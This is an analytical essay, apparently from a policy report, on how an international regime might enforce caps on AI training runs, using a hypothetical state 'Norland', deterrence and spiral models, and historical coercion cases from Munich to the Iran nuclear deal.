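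The game developers drew their lessons from 43 games over four years. In their experience, disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI development but did not stop it, and made relations between the teams less stable. If the same happened in reality, a regime that cut off chips would gain time but might have to use it to repair relations.

The games are more useful for finding possible reactions than for estimating how likely each one is. Players know that nobody will die if they order an attack, and the organisers decided in advance that AI would become extremely powerful. A team told to play a government in a race may also race because that seems to be the point of the game.

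### American chip controls

The nearest real case is the American effort to limit China's access to advanced chips, which expanded sharply in October 2022. China responded by investing heavily in its own chip industry and, in 2023, by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. Asia Times reported that by July 2026, Chinese commentators broadly agreed that more American controls would only push their country's firms towards self-sufficiency. This looks like the reaction the spiral model predicts. But China had set out to make more of its own chips years before 2022, so the controls probably strengthened an existing policy.

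The case is also a poor test of an enforcement threat, because the United States withheld the chips regardless of whether China limited its training runs. In the inequality, *q* and *a* were about equal, so (*q* − *a*)*C* was close to zero and China had nothing to gain by holding back. China's response therefore helps to show how a state reacts when a rival tries to weaken it, but not how it would react to a penalty that it could avoid. A fairer test would be to sell China chips while inspectors confirmed that it was respecting an agreed cap, and to stop sales if it broke the cap. The controls may have made such a threat less effective in future, because China has less to lose if it makes more of its own chips.

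### A smaller state facing both powers

If Norland had no nuclear weapons and imported all its chips, its position would be very different from China's. The United States and China together could cut it off from most of what it needed for a large training run. While they remain rivals, however, Norland might turn to one for help when the other threatened it. China's AI partnerships with 28 countries suggest that it would have some interest in helping. If the two countries enforced limits jointly, Norland would lose this option and punishment would be more likely.

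The United States and China have reasons to enforce limits together even if they distrust each other. Root finds cooperation against proliferation possible when risks are shared. Fearon thinks the two countries could have a common interest in keeping AI from helping terrorists and other groups build weapons of mass destruction, though he expects AI's many civilian uses to make this extremely difficult.

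Fear would also give Norland less reason to cheat, because one AI model above the cap would probably do little to protect it against two much stronger countries. Its *S* would be low even if its leaders were sure that both powers were hostile. A model that helped it build nuclear or biological weapons would be an exception. Fearon thinks advanced AI might make such weapons easier to obtain, and Norland would see from North Korea what nuclear weapons are worth to a weak state. In that case, a threat to enforce the AI cap could increase Norland's interest in a nuclear programme.

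In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage proposes a way to make penalties depend on a state's behaviour. Access to new chips, chip-design tools and perhaps large cloud-computing services would depend on meeting agreed standards, which auditors would check. A confirmed violation could end exports or even lead suppliers to switch off the hardware remotely. He would also reward compliance, for example with early access to the commercial benefits of AI. Norland would then know what it had to do to keep its chips, whereas the American controls on China never specified this.

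Brundage distinguishes such threats from a preemptive strike because they are based on well-defined standards that a state has broken. Norland might accept this distinction in principle but still object that the two countries with the strongest AI wrote the standards, especially if the cap did not also apply to them.

Threats against a dependent state are therefore more likely to follow the deterrence model, as American sanctions did when they discouraged such states from starting nuclear weapons programmes. But no pair of rival powers has tried to enforce an AI limit on a third country. The prediction also assumes that the rivals would keep working together once they began losing trade or allies because of the penalties.

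### A company facing its own government

A company has much less reason than a state to see enforcement as a foreign enemy's threat to its survival. Its government already has courts, inspectors and police, and the company does not normally arm itself against them. A larger AI model would give it little protection from a hostile regulator, so *S* is close to zero and the company can mostly weigh its potential gains against its potential losses.

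Suppose a banned training run would be worth $10 billion to a company that thinks it has a 50% chance of being caught. A $15 billion fine would not deter the company, because the expected cost is $7.5 billion. The threat of losing chips and licences worth $30 billion would deter it, because the expected cost rises to $15 billion. The deterrence model fits this case well, as long as the company thinks it would keep those assets by complying.

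Companies do fear one another. Brundage argues that competition already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety and security. Abraham and colleagues mention that Google co-founder Sergey Brin urged the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI. A company might welcome a penalty that applied equally to its competitors, because it could then be careful without falling behind. It would welcome the penalty much less if foreign competitors were exempt.

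Detecting violations could be harder than choosing the penalty. Axios reports that technology firms in the role-playing game Intelligence Rising often stressed safety to governments while giving it a lower priority internally. The game gives only a hint of how real companies would behave, but that is a good reason for regulators to examine a company's computing records and not rely on its assurances. Regulators would also have to protect companies that reported their own accidents, because companies would report less if an honest report brought the same penalty as a concealed violation.

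The government's own ambitions may be the largest obstacle. Officials who think their country is racing a hostile rival may not want to shut down its best AI company for breaking a rule. If the company knows this, its estimate of *q* could be low even if the law is severe. An agreement between the United States and China would make domestic penalties more believable, because each government could punish its own companies with less fear of giving the other a lead. Vaynman and Volpe also expect some companies to cooperate for commercial reasons, such as winning government contracts at higher prices or keeping access to lucrative markets. Those incentives would be most useful where a government could punish a company but was reluctant to.

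## How could an AI regime tell which response it will get?

A company that hides a training run from its own government is probably after money, but a state's motive for hiding one from an AI regime is harder to guess. A greedy Norland would buy surplus chips to gain power, hide them so that nobody could stop it, and protest at sanctions because they got in its way. A frightened Norland would buy the same chips for protection, hide them from saboteurs, and protest because the sanctions seemed to confirm its fears. The other members would see the same purchases, secrecy and protests in either case, so they could learn little about Norland's motives from the behaviour most likely to alarm them.

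### Starting from even odds

The members can still learn something if one kind of state behaves this way more often than the other. Suppose they think Norland is equally likely to be greedy or frightened, leaving aside the possibility that it is both. They find that it is keeping the purpose of its data centre secret. They estimate that 80 per cent of greedy states in Norland's position would do this, as would 70 per cent of frightened ones. Out of 100 greedy and 100 frightened states, 150 would be secretive, and 80 of those would be greedy. The chance that Norland is greedy therefore rises only from 50 to 53 per cent.

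The members now propose that each side open its largest data centres to the other's inspectors, who would measure how the chips were being used without reading the data or models on them. The members think 80 per cent of greedy states would refuse but only 30 per cent of frightened ones, because the offer would protect a frightened state's secrets and let it inspect the other side. If Norland refuses, the chance that it is greedy rises from 50 to 73 per cent.

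| What Norland does | Greedy states that would do it | Frightened states that would do it | Chance that Norland is greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Keeps its project secret** | 80% | 70% | 53% |
| **Is open about its project** | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| **Refuses the inspection offer** | 80% | 30% | 73% |
| **Accepts the inspection offer** | 20% | 70% | 22% |

Secrecy and refusal are equally common among greedy states. Refusal is better evidence of greed only because frightened states refuse less often than they keep secrets. To judge a sign, the members have to ask how a frightened state would behave, which people who mean no harm find hard to imagine. If 60 per cent of frightened states would in fact refuse, a refusal should raise the chance that a state is greedy to only 57 per cent.

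Several weak signs can add up, but slowly. Each sign multiplies the odds of greed by the ratio of its two percentages, which is about 1.14 for secrecy and 2.67 for refusal. It would take eight independent signs as weak as secrecy to move the odds further than one refusal does, and signs are rarely independent. A government that decides to hide a project will probably also classify its budget, restrict its staff and turn away journalists. An analyst who counts these as four separate signs overstates the evidence, because they all result from one decision.

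### Why a useful sign is costly to fake

A greedy state that knows what the members are looking for will try to look frightened or harmless. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argues that trustworthy states can be told apart from untrustworthy ones only if they are more willing to take risks for the sake of cooperation. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, adds that a signal can be credible even if sending it doesn't hurt an honest state, as long as it would hurt a dishonest one. Norland would lose nothing by announcing peaceful aims, whatever its intentions, but giving up its surplus chips would hurt it much more if it was planning a run above the cap.

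For the same reason, a state's obedience under heavy pressure is weak evidence of its motives. If a severe penalty would make 90 per cent of greedy states and 95 per cent of frightened ones comply, compliance lowers the chance that a state is greedy only from 50 per cent to 49 per cent. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* describes a similar tension between getting a state to cooperate now and learning whether to trust it later.

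In Kydd's arms-race model, a cooperative step had to be too risky for a greedy state to copy but not too risky for a frightened one to try. In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) use a later model of Kydd's to explain which steps qualify. They tested it on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates. Players met in pairs for two rounds and chose in each whether to cooperate. Some were "benign" and others "hostile", and each player knew only the chance, *t*, that the other was benign. In the second round they could earn the following amounts:

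| Outcome | Benign player earns | Hostile player earns |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | $1.00 | $0.67 |
| **Player exploits the other's cooperation** | $0.67 | $1.00 |
| **Neither cooperates** | $0.33 | $0.33 |
| **Player cooperates alone** | $0 | $0 |

First-round earnings were these amounts multiplied by *α*, so a small *α* meant low stakes. A hostile player that cooperates in the first round gives up *α* × 33 cents, whatever the other player does. But it may win the trust of a benign partner and gain an extra 67 cents by cheating in the second round. The chance of meeting such a partner is *t*, so pretending to be benign raises the player's expected earnings when *α* is less than 2*t*.

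A benign player also risks *α* × 33 cents by cooperating first. But if its partner is benign too, it gains that amount immediately and another 67 cents in the second round. When *t* is below one half, it should take the risk as long as *α* is less than 2*t* / (1 − 2*t*). The first round therefore separates the two kinds of player when

2*t* < *α* < 2*t* / (1 − 2*t*).

If *t* is one third, *α* can be between 0.67 and 2, but only between 0.20 and 0.25 if *t* is one tenth. Kydd concluded that peaceful states can always find a suitable first step, however little they trust each other. That is true in the model, but states with very little trust have to judge the step almost exactly.

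The players behaved roughly as the model predicts, though less neatly. Benign players accounted for less than 60 per cent of first-round cooperation at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest. Higher stakes made cooperation better evidence that a player was benign, but fewer benign players were willing to risk it. When *t* was one third, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at middling stakes. Governments may reason more carefully than students playing for a dollar, but they also have far more to lose if they trust the wrong state.

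Even honest states often have reason to avoid gestures of restraint, which usually leave them more exposed. Norland, for example, might keep its chips because it feared a neighbour outside the regime. By contrast, Yoder points out that showing resolve with a public threat does a state no harm if it means to carry the threat out.

An honest Norland could make a cheaper gesture by depositing money that it would lose only if it broke the cap. It would expect the money back if it trusted the inspectors not to accuse it wrongly. But a greedy Norland that was confident of escaping detection would pay the deposit too.

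### Five signs

The table lists five signs that the members could look for, and how each could mislead them.

| Sign | Points towards fear | Points towards greed | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Response to a small concession** | Norland gets a delayed chip shipment and postpones its run. | It takes the chips and demands more. | A patient greedy state returns the favour. A frightened one suspects a trick. |
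| **Response to safeguarded inspection** | It accepts, or says which extra safeguard would satisfy it. | It finds a new objection to every version. | A greedy state opens one site and works at another. A frightened one distrusts the inspectors. |
| **Building beyond defensive need** | It slows down once it has other protection. | It keeps building after the danger has passed. | The members underestimate how much danger they pose. |
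| **Secrecy after threats** | It was open until someone threatened it. | It hid the project from the start. | Greedy states also hide more when threatened. |
| **Internal debates** | Officials argue about sabotage and isolation. | They argue about markets and influence. | Officials plant leaks, or the people talking are not the people deciding. |

The inspection offer is probably the most useful of these, because Norland has to answer it and the members know exactly what they offered. But it works only if the terms are fair. If the offer neither protected Norland's secrets nor gave it access to the other members' sites, perhaps 70 per cent of frightened states would refuse it, so a refusal would be no better evidence than secrecy.

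Even fair terms may not persuade a very frightened state. *Accepting Vulnerability in the making of the INF Treaty* examines the 1987 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. It argues that a state must come to trust its opponent before it will make itself vulnerable by accepting verification. The inspection test is therefore least reliable for the most frightened states. The members could try to reduce this problem by inspecting one site first and adding others as trust grew.

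The members could also offer limits that bind both sides. IAPS suggests that if China were worried enough about superintelligence to attack American projects, it would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown. Likewise, if Norland is acting out of fear, it should welcome a cap on the models it fears. Norland can use the same test on the members. If they will not open their own data centres or limit their training runs, it has reason to think they want to stay ahead of it.

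*Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* recommends step-by-step agreements because they let each side test the other's good faith at limited risk. A bad response to a small concession may be more informative than a good one. Suppose a state is equally likely to be greedy or frightened, and that 40 per cent of greedy states would react to a concession by demanding more, compared with 10 per cent of frightened ones. A demand for more would raise the chance that the state is greedy to 80 per cent, but a cooperative response would lower it only to 40 per cent, because most greedy states would also cooperate for the moment, especially if they expected to be stronger later.

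Like Chamberlain, British military chiefs asked whether Germany was building more than it needed for defence. In the autumn of 1936, they came to see its intentions as more hostile once they realised that it was seeking superiority in arms and not just parity. Norland's surplus of chips is harder to interpret, because Norland faces nineteen other members and might not feel safe even if it matched the strongest of them. The members could offer it another form of protection, such as help in defending its networks. If they were sure that Norland believed the offer, and it still kept building at the same pace, they would have better evidence that it wanted more than safety.

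Outsiders may also give up trying to distinguish civilian from military purposes. In Kot's account, the United States had since the 1990s approved sales of dual-use technology to civilian buyers in China and blocked those that would directly help its military. As officials found it harder to tell the two kinds of buyer apart, they moved towards restrictions on the whole country. If the members did this to Norland, its hospitals and its army would both lose their chips, and Norland would gain nothing by keeping the two separate.

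Proof that Norland was building more than it needed for defence would not show why. Yoder lists four possible reasons for China's claims in the South China Sea: natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping, and national identity. Only some of these threaten important American interests, and a hostile state has an incentive to claim the harmless ones. Nazi Germany, for example, said that it wanted only to unite ethnic Germans. Norland might want a larger model for prestige or for its software industry, which would be greedy in Glaser's sense but much less dangerous than a bid to dominate its neighbours. It could also claim either motive to hide such a bid.

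A threat of sabotage gives even frightened states a reason for secrecy, so secrecy, like hardening, is weaker evidence of greed after a threat than before one. The members therefore need to know when the secrecy began. If 20 per cent of frightened states and 80 per cent of greedy ones would hide a large project before any threat, such early secrecy would raise the chance that a state is greedy from 50 to 80 per cent. A regime that threatens sabotage early loses one of its better ways to tell greedy states from frightened ones. Even secrecy that began before any threat is not conclusive, because Norland may have expected one.

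Internal debates could come closest to revealing motive, if outsiders had reliable access to them. *Accepting Vulnerability* traces how Mikhail Gorbachev came to trust the United States more, partly through his inner circle and partly because he recognised how mutual fear was driving the rivalry. An outsider who could follow those conversations would have learned far more than by counting missiles. In Norland, the members might look at whether the finance minister or the head of the security service controlled the data centre, and which of their allies had been promoted. Appointments are harder to fake than speeches, because a government that puts the wrong people in charge has to live with their decisions.

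A long record of friendly behaviour is also some evidence of a state's intentions. In the model in *Costly Concealment* (2022), states can reassure each other just by keeping up a cooperative public line, because doing so has drawbacks for a hostile state that is secretly making other plans. This challenges the usual view that such a line is "cheap talk". Ten years of cooperative behaviour by Norland would therefore be better evidence of its intentions than a friendly speech made after the members had discovered its chips.

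### How much of an AI project can outsiders see?

Most of these signs assume that the members know roughly what Norland is building. Jason Ross Arnold, writing for AI Frontiers, gives four reasons to doubt that rivals could observe each other's progress well enough:

- **Poor measures.** Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm or a more efficient way of learning from data may matter just as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 partly because it needed much less hardware than comparable American models.
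- **Speed.** A laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it before its rivals understood what had happened.
- **Many sites.** Work on advanced AI is spread across companies and locations, and each one takes effort to watch.
- **Spying as provocation.** An agent who monitors a project can also steal from it, so the target may not believe that the spying is only for safety.

Arnold warns that American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service and wrongly conclude that it was racing ahead. He also warns that they might miss a new model design altogether. A government that fears missing a real advance more than it fears a false alarm will tend to attack on weak evidence. Its rival may foresee this and decide to attack first.

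IAPS is more optimistic about detection. It expects China to follow American AI closely, and American security to be too weak to prevent this. It also expects even a very rapid advance to take months or years, because progress has been fairly steady so far. It adds that spies can track a project more easily than anyone can predict its effects. This disagreement is about two large powers with capable intelligence services. A coalition watching Norland might find monitoring easier if it made all of Norland's chips and knew how many it had sold.

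Poor observation also weakens the evidence about motive. Suppose 60 per cent of greedy states and 20 per cent of frightened ones would build more than they needed for defence. If the members could observe building perfectly, seeing Norland build too much would raise their estimate of the chance that it is greedy from 50 per cent to 75 per cent. If their analysts were wrong a quarter of the time, they would report excessive building in 55 per cent of greedy states and 35 per cent of frightened ones, and such a report should raise the estimate to only 61 per cent. The members need no spies to learn whether Norland has accepted an offer, which is another reason to prefer signs that depend on its answers.

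### How leaders and intelligence services judge motives

Officials do not weigh evidence as neatly as one can in arithmetic. Before her experiment with Israeli politicians, Keren Yarhi-Milo went through more than 30,000 archival documents for *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), which compares British judgements of Nazi Germany in the 1930s with American judgements of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term. In all three cases, political leaders relied on different evidence from their intelligence services.

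Leaders gave great weight to personal impressions. Neville Chamberlain and other British officials drew conclusions from how Hitler behaved and what he promised in private meetings, and this contributed to a disastrous misjudgement. Reagan's view of Soviet intentions changed largely through his meetings with Gorbachev, which helped him make sense of Gorbachev's costly concessions and contributed to a peaceful settlement. Norland's president might convince a visiting prime minister that the country was only frightened, whether or not it was true.

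Intelligence services mostly counted weapons, which they knew how to do. British military chiefs tried to predict when Germany would go to war from when its forces would be ready. In April 1938 they thought this would not be before January 1942, but the war began in September 1939. American estimates of the Soviet Union were sometimes circular, because analysts predicted its future forces from assumptions about its intentions, then inferred its intentions from the predicted forces. Analysts watching Norland could make the same mistake if they assumed it was planning a huge training run, estimated its hidden chips from that assumption, and then cited the estimate as proof of its plans.

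Leaders also tended to see what they already expected. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, still regarded the Soviet Union as expansionist after Gorbachev had made concessions that required real sacrifice. Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, still thought it merely opportunistic after it had invaded Afghanistan, though the invasion changed Carter's mind. Yarhi-Milo did not assess which officials were right about their adversaries. Her findings show that even an action that requires great sacrifice can fail to convince the people it is meant to reassure or warn.

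Distrust makes this worse because, as *Trust and Missed Opportunities* argues, it can lead policymakers to dismiss the other side's cooperative signals or proposals. Yoder and Haynes found some sign of this in their experiment. Among benign players for whom it made sense to cooperate first, those who refused later guessed their partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those who cooperated. Their trust in their partner also rose less after they saw the partner cooperate. The danger for the regime is that members who already think Norland is malicious will explain away anything it does. They may assume that it has something to hide if it refuses inspection, and that it has moved the evidence if it accepts.

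The members could guard against this by each writing down, before they make an offer, how likely a greedy state and a frightened state would be to accept it. A member that gave the same figure for both would be admitting that Norland's answer could not change its mind, and the others could ask what evidence would. Officials who expected Norland to be greedy could also estimate how a frightened state would behave, and have people who knew Norland well check their figures. If Norland then accepted, nobody could easily claim to have expected it all along.

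## How should a regime use threats while it is unsure?

Even a good test would leave the members of an AI regime unsure about Norland. In the earlier example, a refusal to accept inspections raised the chance that Norland was greedy to 73 per cent, which left a 27 per cent chance that it was only frightened. The members would have to decide whether to threaten Norland without knowing its motive.

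### A rule for deciding

The members can make two mistakes. If they threaten a frightened Norland, they provoke it and suffer a loss *L*. If they leave a greedy Norland alone, it does damage *D* that a threat would have prevented. Let *g* be the chance that Norland is greedy. On average a threat costs the members (1 − *g*)*L* and saves them *gD*, so they should make it only if

*g* > *L* / (*L* + *D*).

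Suppose that provoking a frightened Norland would do 3 units of harm, mostly through lost trade and goodwill. A member who expects Norland's training run to do only modest harm (*D* = 1) should be more than 75 per cent sure that Norland is greedy before threatening it. A member who thinks the run could end in disaster (*D* = 9) needs to be only 25 per cent sure. If both put the chance at 50 per cent, the second will favour a threat and the first will oppose it. People who most fear an AI catastrophe can therefore accept threats on weaker evidence without believing that Norland is more likely to be greedy.

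But the second member may have left out the damage the AI model itself could do. If Norland starts its run because the threat frightened it, it will build the same model it would have built out of greed. If the danger is that nobody could control the model, Norland's motive hardly affects the damage. The harm from provoking Norland is then 3 for the quarrel plus 9 for the disaster. If Norland also hurries and skips safety checks, the disaster might be twice as bad.

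| What the member expects | *L* | *D* | Threaten if the chance of greed exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The run would do modest harm** | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| **The run could be a disaster, but a provoked Norland would only sulk** | 3 | 9 | 25% |
| **A provoked Norland would start the same run** | 12 | 9 | 57% |
| **A provoked Norland would start it in a hurry** | 21 | 9 | 70% |

If *L* includes all of *D*, the threshold stays above 50 per cent, however severe the disaster. Fear of catastrophe therefore justifies threats on weak evidence only if provocation would not make the catastrophe more likely.

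The rule also shows when it is worth waiting. In the third row, if the members think Norland is equally likely to be frightened or greedy, they should not threaten yet, and their expected loss from holding back is half of 9, or 4.5. Suppose they instead make the inspection offer first and threaten only if Norland refuses. A frightened Norland would wrongly be threatened 15 per cent of the time, because it refuses, and a greedy one would escape the threat 10 per cent of the time, because it accepts. The members' expected loss falls to 2.7, so the offer is worth making as long as the delay adds less than 1.8 to that loss. It might add more if the run were due to start within days.

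So far we have assumed that a threat always restrains a greedy state and always provokes a frightened one. Real threats are less reliable. If a threat restrains a greedy Norland with probability *r* and provokes a frightened one with probability *s*, the threshold becomes *sL* / (*sL* + *rD*). With *L* = 12, *D* = 9 and *r* at two-thirds, a clumsy threat that provokes three in four frightened states is worth making only if the chance that Norland is greedy is above 60 per cent. For a careful threat that provokes only one in four, the threshold falls to 33 per cent. The members may find it easier to improve the threat than to find out what Norland wants.

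### The assurance dilemma

Strengthening a threat does not always improve it. Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, used the Iranian nuclear negotiations to examine what he calls the assurance dilemma, in which whatever makes a threat more believable tends to make the promise to spare a complying state less believable. If two members of the regime station bombers near Norland, its leaders will take the threat of an air strike more seriously, but they will also have more reason to doubt that complying would spare them, because the bombers will still be there afterward.

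In the inequality *G* + *hS* > (*q* − *a*)*C*, the bombers raise both *q*, the perceived chance of punishment for cheating, and *a*, the chance of punishment despite complying. If *q* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and *a* from 0.1 to 0.4, the difference is still 0.4, so the members have gained nothing. They have probably raised *h* as well.

*The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) reports that strong states get their way only about a third of the time, and the dilemma may help explain why. The book's conclusion, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, gives an example from crime. In May 2017 the WannaCry virus locked the files on 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 for each. The threat was credible because the damage was already done, but victims had no reason to think that paying would restore their files. After a week only about 300 had paid.

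Pauly's main evidence comes from efforts to stop nuclear weapons programmes in South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. In his account, doubts about assurance held up agreement more often than doubts about the threat. Four countries are a small sample, and a government that intends to refuse anyway has a motive to claim that it would be punished even if it complied. But recordings of Saddam Hussein's private meetings with his advisers show Iraq making concessions in the 1990s, then stopping once he concluded that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions.

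The survey in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* suggests that a record of restraint can strengthen a state's promise to demand nothing more without weakening its threat. Its 1,028 American respondents considered an imagined Chinese demand for islands that Japan administers. Some read that China had kept an earlier territorial bargain with Vietnam, and others that it had gone back to Vietnam for more. Those who read that China had kept its bargain were about 13 per cent less willing to resist, and they found its threat no less believable.

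Greater Chinese power also reduced resistance on balance, because it made the threat more credible to a greater degree than it made the promise less credible. That may not hold in other cases. The typical respondent thought China about as likely as not to carry out its threat, so greater power could still raise that estimate considerably. If Norland faced the United States and China together, it would already believe the threat, and a further show of strength might only make the promise less credible.

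### Before or during a crisis

A penalty agreed in advance does fairly well under both the deterrence model and the spiral model. Bell and colleagues (2023), like Miller, credit standing American sanctions policies with deterring states from starting nuclear programmes. A rule that applies to every state is also less alarming than one aimed at Norland.

The political scientist Kenneth Oye's distinction between extortion and explanation helps to show why such a rule is less alarming. An extortionist creates a link between two issues ("do this, or I will hurt you"), whereas someone who explains points to a link that already exists ("if you do this, I will have to respond"). Members are closer to explaining if they cite a clause that Norland signed, but will look more like extortionists if they invent a penalty after finding the chips.

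Demands made during a crisis can still work. Miller's doctoral dissertation, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, uses Pakistan and Taiwan to show that a credible threat of sanctions can stop a programme already under way. It found that this works only if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the likelihood of sanctions. A crisis demand might therefore stop Norland if it imported its chips and had never taken the treaty's penalties seriously, but it would do little if Norland had expected the penalties and gone ahead anyway.

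The members could go further and make the penalty automatic. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran came with a "snapback" procedure. If one party reported a serious violation to the UN Security Council, the old sanctions returned unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Such a rule makes *q* depend less on the members' resolve. But it is only as sound as the evidence that triggers it, and the members need a reliable way to stop the penalty. In 1940 a German commander threatened to bomb Rotterdam unless it surrendered. The city surrendered, but his order to call off the raid reached the air base too late, and the bombers dropped 60 tons of explosives.

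Penalties can also end automatically. Pauly recommends giving sanctions an expiry date, partly because politicians dislike voting for anything that looks like a reward to an adversary. Between 2009 and 2019, the US Treasury's sanctions office added twice as many people, companies, ships and aircraft to its lists as it removed. A promise to lift sanctions is also harder to keep than a promise not to launch an air strike, because the government has to act rather than simply hold back. The members would therefore be less able to reassure Norland if they imposed sanctions before negotiating.

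### Alone or together

Rival powers have worked together on such limits before. Bell and colleagues write that the United States built the nonproliferation regime partly by collaborating with the Soviet Union. Joint enforcement would keep Norland from playing one power off against another, and it could also make the promise of restraint more credible. Pauly suggests that the assurance dilemma may be worse when one country dominates the world, because no other power can restrain it. If sabotage needed the consent of both Washington and Beijing, each could block the other from attacking Norland for its own purposes.

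A coalition has a weakness that a single state lacks, because a target will not concede to one member if it expects another to punish it anyway. Pauly calls members "spoilers" if they want more than the others do and can punish the target on their own. Before Iran accepted limits in 2015, Israel had decided against independent air strikes for the time being, and American legislation had limited how far Congress could interfere with sanctions relief.

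In the Norland case, the two members that hinted at sabotage are potential spoilers. The other eighteen might offer generous terms and still fail to reassure Norland, because they don't control those two. Joint enforcement therefore reassures a frightened state only if the members also give up the right to act alone, which Article XII of the draft superintelligence treaty would let them keep. The drawback is that either of the two could then veto a justified penalty, and a greedy Norland would try to befriend one of them.

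### Narrow or open-ended demands

South Africa refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s and 1980s. Its leaders believed that the sanctions against it were also aimed at apartheid, so a nuclear concession would bring no relief. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program after the Obama administration separated the nuclear demands and the sanctions tied to them from disputes over missiles and foreign policy. A regime that wants Norland to obey the cap should leave Norland's human rights record and trade policy to other negotiations, with separate penalties.

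The most serious failure Pauly describes is the American oil embargo on Japan. Franklin Roosevelt wanted to keep Tokyo guessing, or, in a phrase of the time, to "slip a noose around Japan's neck". On 28 August 1941 the Japanese ambassador offered significant concessions, and on 3 September Roosevelt added two conditions. Talks resumed in November, and on the 26th the Americans added ten more demands. Japan's leaders concluded that the embargo would continue whatever they did. Jervis read the crisis as a clash of incompatible aims. If he was right that Japan would never have given up its dominance of China, a narrower demand might only have postponed the war, but the added demands still gave Japan a reason to stop looking for a bargain.

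A demand can also grow because a concession reveals something new. Suppose the members know of 10,000 surplus chips, and Norland admits to having 30,000. The members might then demand that Norland dismantle the whole site. If Norland expects this, it will keep quiet about the other 20,000. Iraq in the 1990s tried never to reveal more than it thought its opponents already knew. In 2003 the United States and Britain overcame this problem with Libya by privately sharing what they had learned about its secret nuclear purchases, which showed Muammar Qaddafi that a confession would tell them little. The members could show Norland their evidence, or promise not to penalize it for chips it declares by a certain date. But a greedy Norland might use the amnesty to learn which chips the members had missed.

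Even narrow bargains fail if the stronger side doesn't deliver. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, points out that sanctions on Iraq stayed in place after it had dismantled its weapons programmes. A 1994 agreement froze North Korea's plutonium programme for eight years, but the United States repeatedly delayed what it had promised. North Korea secretly began enriching uranium, and the United States then abandoned the agreement. Britain and the United States helped to overthrow Qaddafi in 2011, and North Korean officials have cited his fate as a reason to keep their weapons. But Iran made its nuclear bargain four years later, so other assurances can sometimes overcome a bad reputation.

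### Denial, punishment and inspection

Denial is less vulnerable to fear than punishment is, and it can also offer better assurance. In Pauly's words, an ideally assuring threat "loses its teeth upon the target's compliance". A tool that could only corrupt a large training run would be harmless to Norland if it was not training anything, but a bomber or an asset freeze could hurt Norland just as badly after it had complied.

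It matters, though, whether denial is open or secret. Suppliers can openly deny Norland a run by selling it chips in small batches or keeping them in a monitored facility. Saboteurs would do it secretly. Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues explains that everyone would notice a large air strike, but a cyberattack or an assassination could go unattributed, which weakens any threat to retaliate. Norland could answer sabotage in kind and expect to escape blame, and each side would then have trouble proving that it had stopped. Open denial avoids these problems, but it has to begin before Norland has the chips.

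If the members do rely on punishment, better inspections are usually a safer way to strengthen it than harsher penalties. Raskolnikov and Dari Mattiacci (2021) use the example of a property developer who is unsure how much tax he owes. An audit may bring a fine, but it also settles how much he owes, so he gains something from more frequent audits and nothing from heavier fines. If the expected penalties are high enough, he may leave the business, just as Norland might leave the regime.

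The same is true of the inequality. With *q* = 0.5, *a* = 0.1 and a penalty of 120, cheating raises a state's expected penalty by 48. Inspectors who caught more cheats and cleared more honest states, without exposing those states' secrets, might move *q* to 0.7 and *a* to 0.05, which would make the increase 78. To get the same increase through severity alone, the members would have to raise the penalty to 195.

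### Threats with promises attached

Since the members do not know which kind of Norland they face, they might offer a reward for complying along with a penalty for refusing. Zagare and Kilgour's *Modeling threats and promises* examines this "carrot and stick" approach as a game. One side makes a demand or leaves things alone. If it makes a demand, the target complies or resists. If the target complies, the first side can keep or break its promise of a reward. If the target resists, the first side can carry out its threat or back down.

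The target's response depends on what it fears most. A "steadfast" target, in their terms, would rather fight than be cheated after complying, but it prefers a fair bargain to humiliating the other side. An "irresolute" target would rather be cheated than fight, and would enjoy making the other side back down. If Norland could see exactly what the regime would do, it would respond as follows.

| What the regime would really do | Steadfast Norland | Irresolute Norland |
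|---|---|---|
| **Keep its promise and carry out its threat** | Complies | Complies |
| **Keep its promise but not carry out its threat** | Complies | Resists |
| **Carry out its threat but break its promise** | Resists | Complies |
| **Neither** | Resists | Resists |

A combined threat and promise works on both kinds of target only if the threat and the promise are both credible. In Zagare's game, the two sides always reach a bargain when everyone knows that both are credible. War never happens in the game as long as each side knows the other's preferences, because neither side makes a demand that would lead to war.

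The approach fails when those preferences are uncertain. Zagare and Kilgour studied a target unsure whether it faces an honest bluffer or a determined cheat (the middle two rows). Suppose Norland values the four possible outcomes at 6, 4, 2 and 0, from best to worst. A steadfast Norland complies only if it thinks the regime is more than 50 per cent likely to be the honest bluffer, and an irresolute one only if it thinks this is less than 50 per cent likely. Anything that makes the regime look kinder but weaker will therefore make a steadfast Norland more likely to comply and an irresolute one less likely, so the members need to show good faith and determination together. Huth's evidence for a "firm-but-flexible" strategy is consistent with this.

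Zagare and Kilgour apply their model to 1938, with Hitler as the side making demands. He threatened war over the Sudetenland but promised that it would be his last territorial claim, and Chamberlain believed him. A week later, at Bad Godesberg, Hitler asked for more. Britain mobilised its navy, France and Czechoslovakia also mobilised, and Hitler, who had thought his opponents irresolute, agreed to the conference at Munich. He had undermined his own promise by raising his demands, as Roosevelt would three years later. Within six months, Hitler broke the promise outright by seizing the rest of Czechoslovakia. The case also shows that an aggressor can use threats and promises as skilfully as a regime can.

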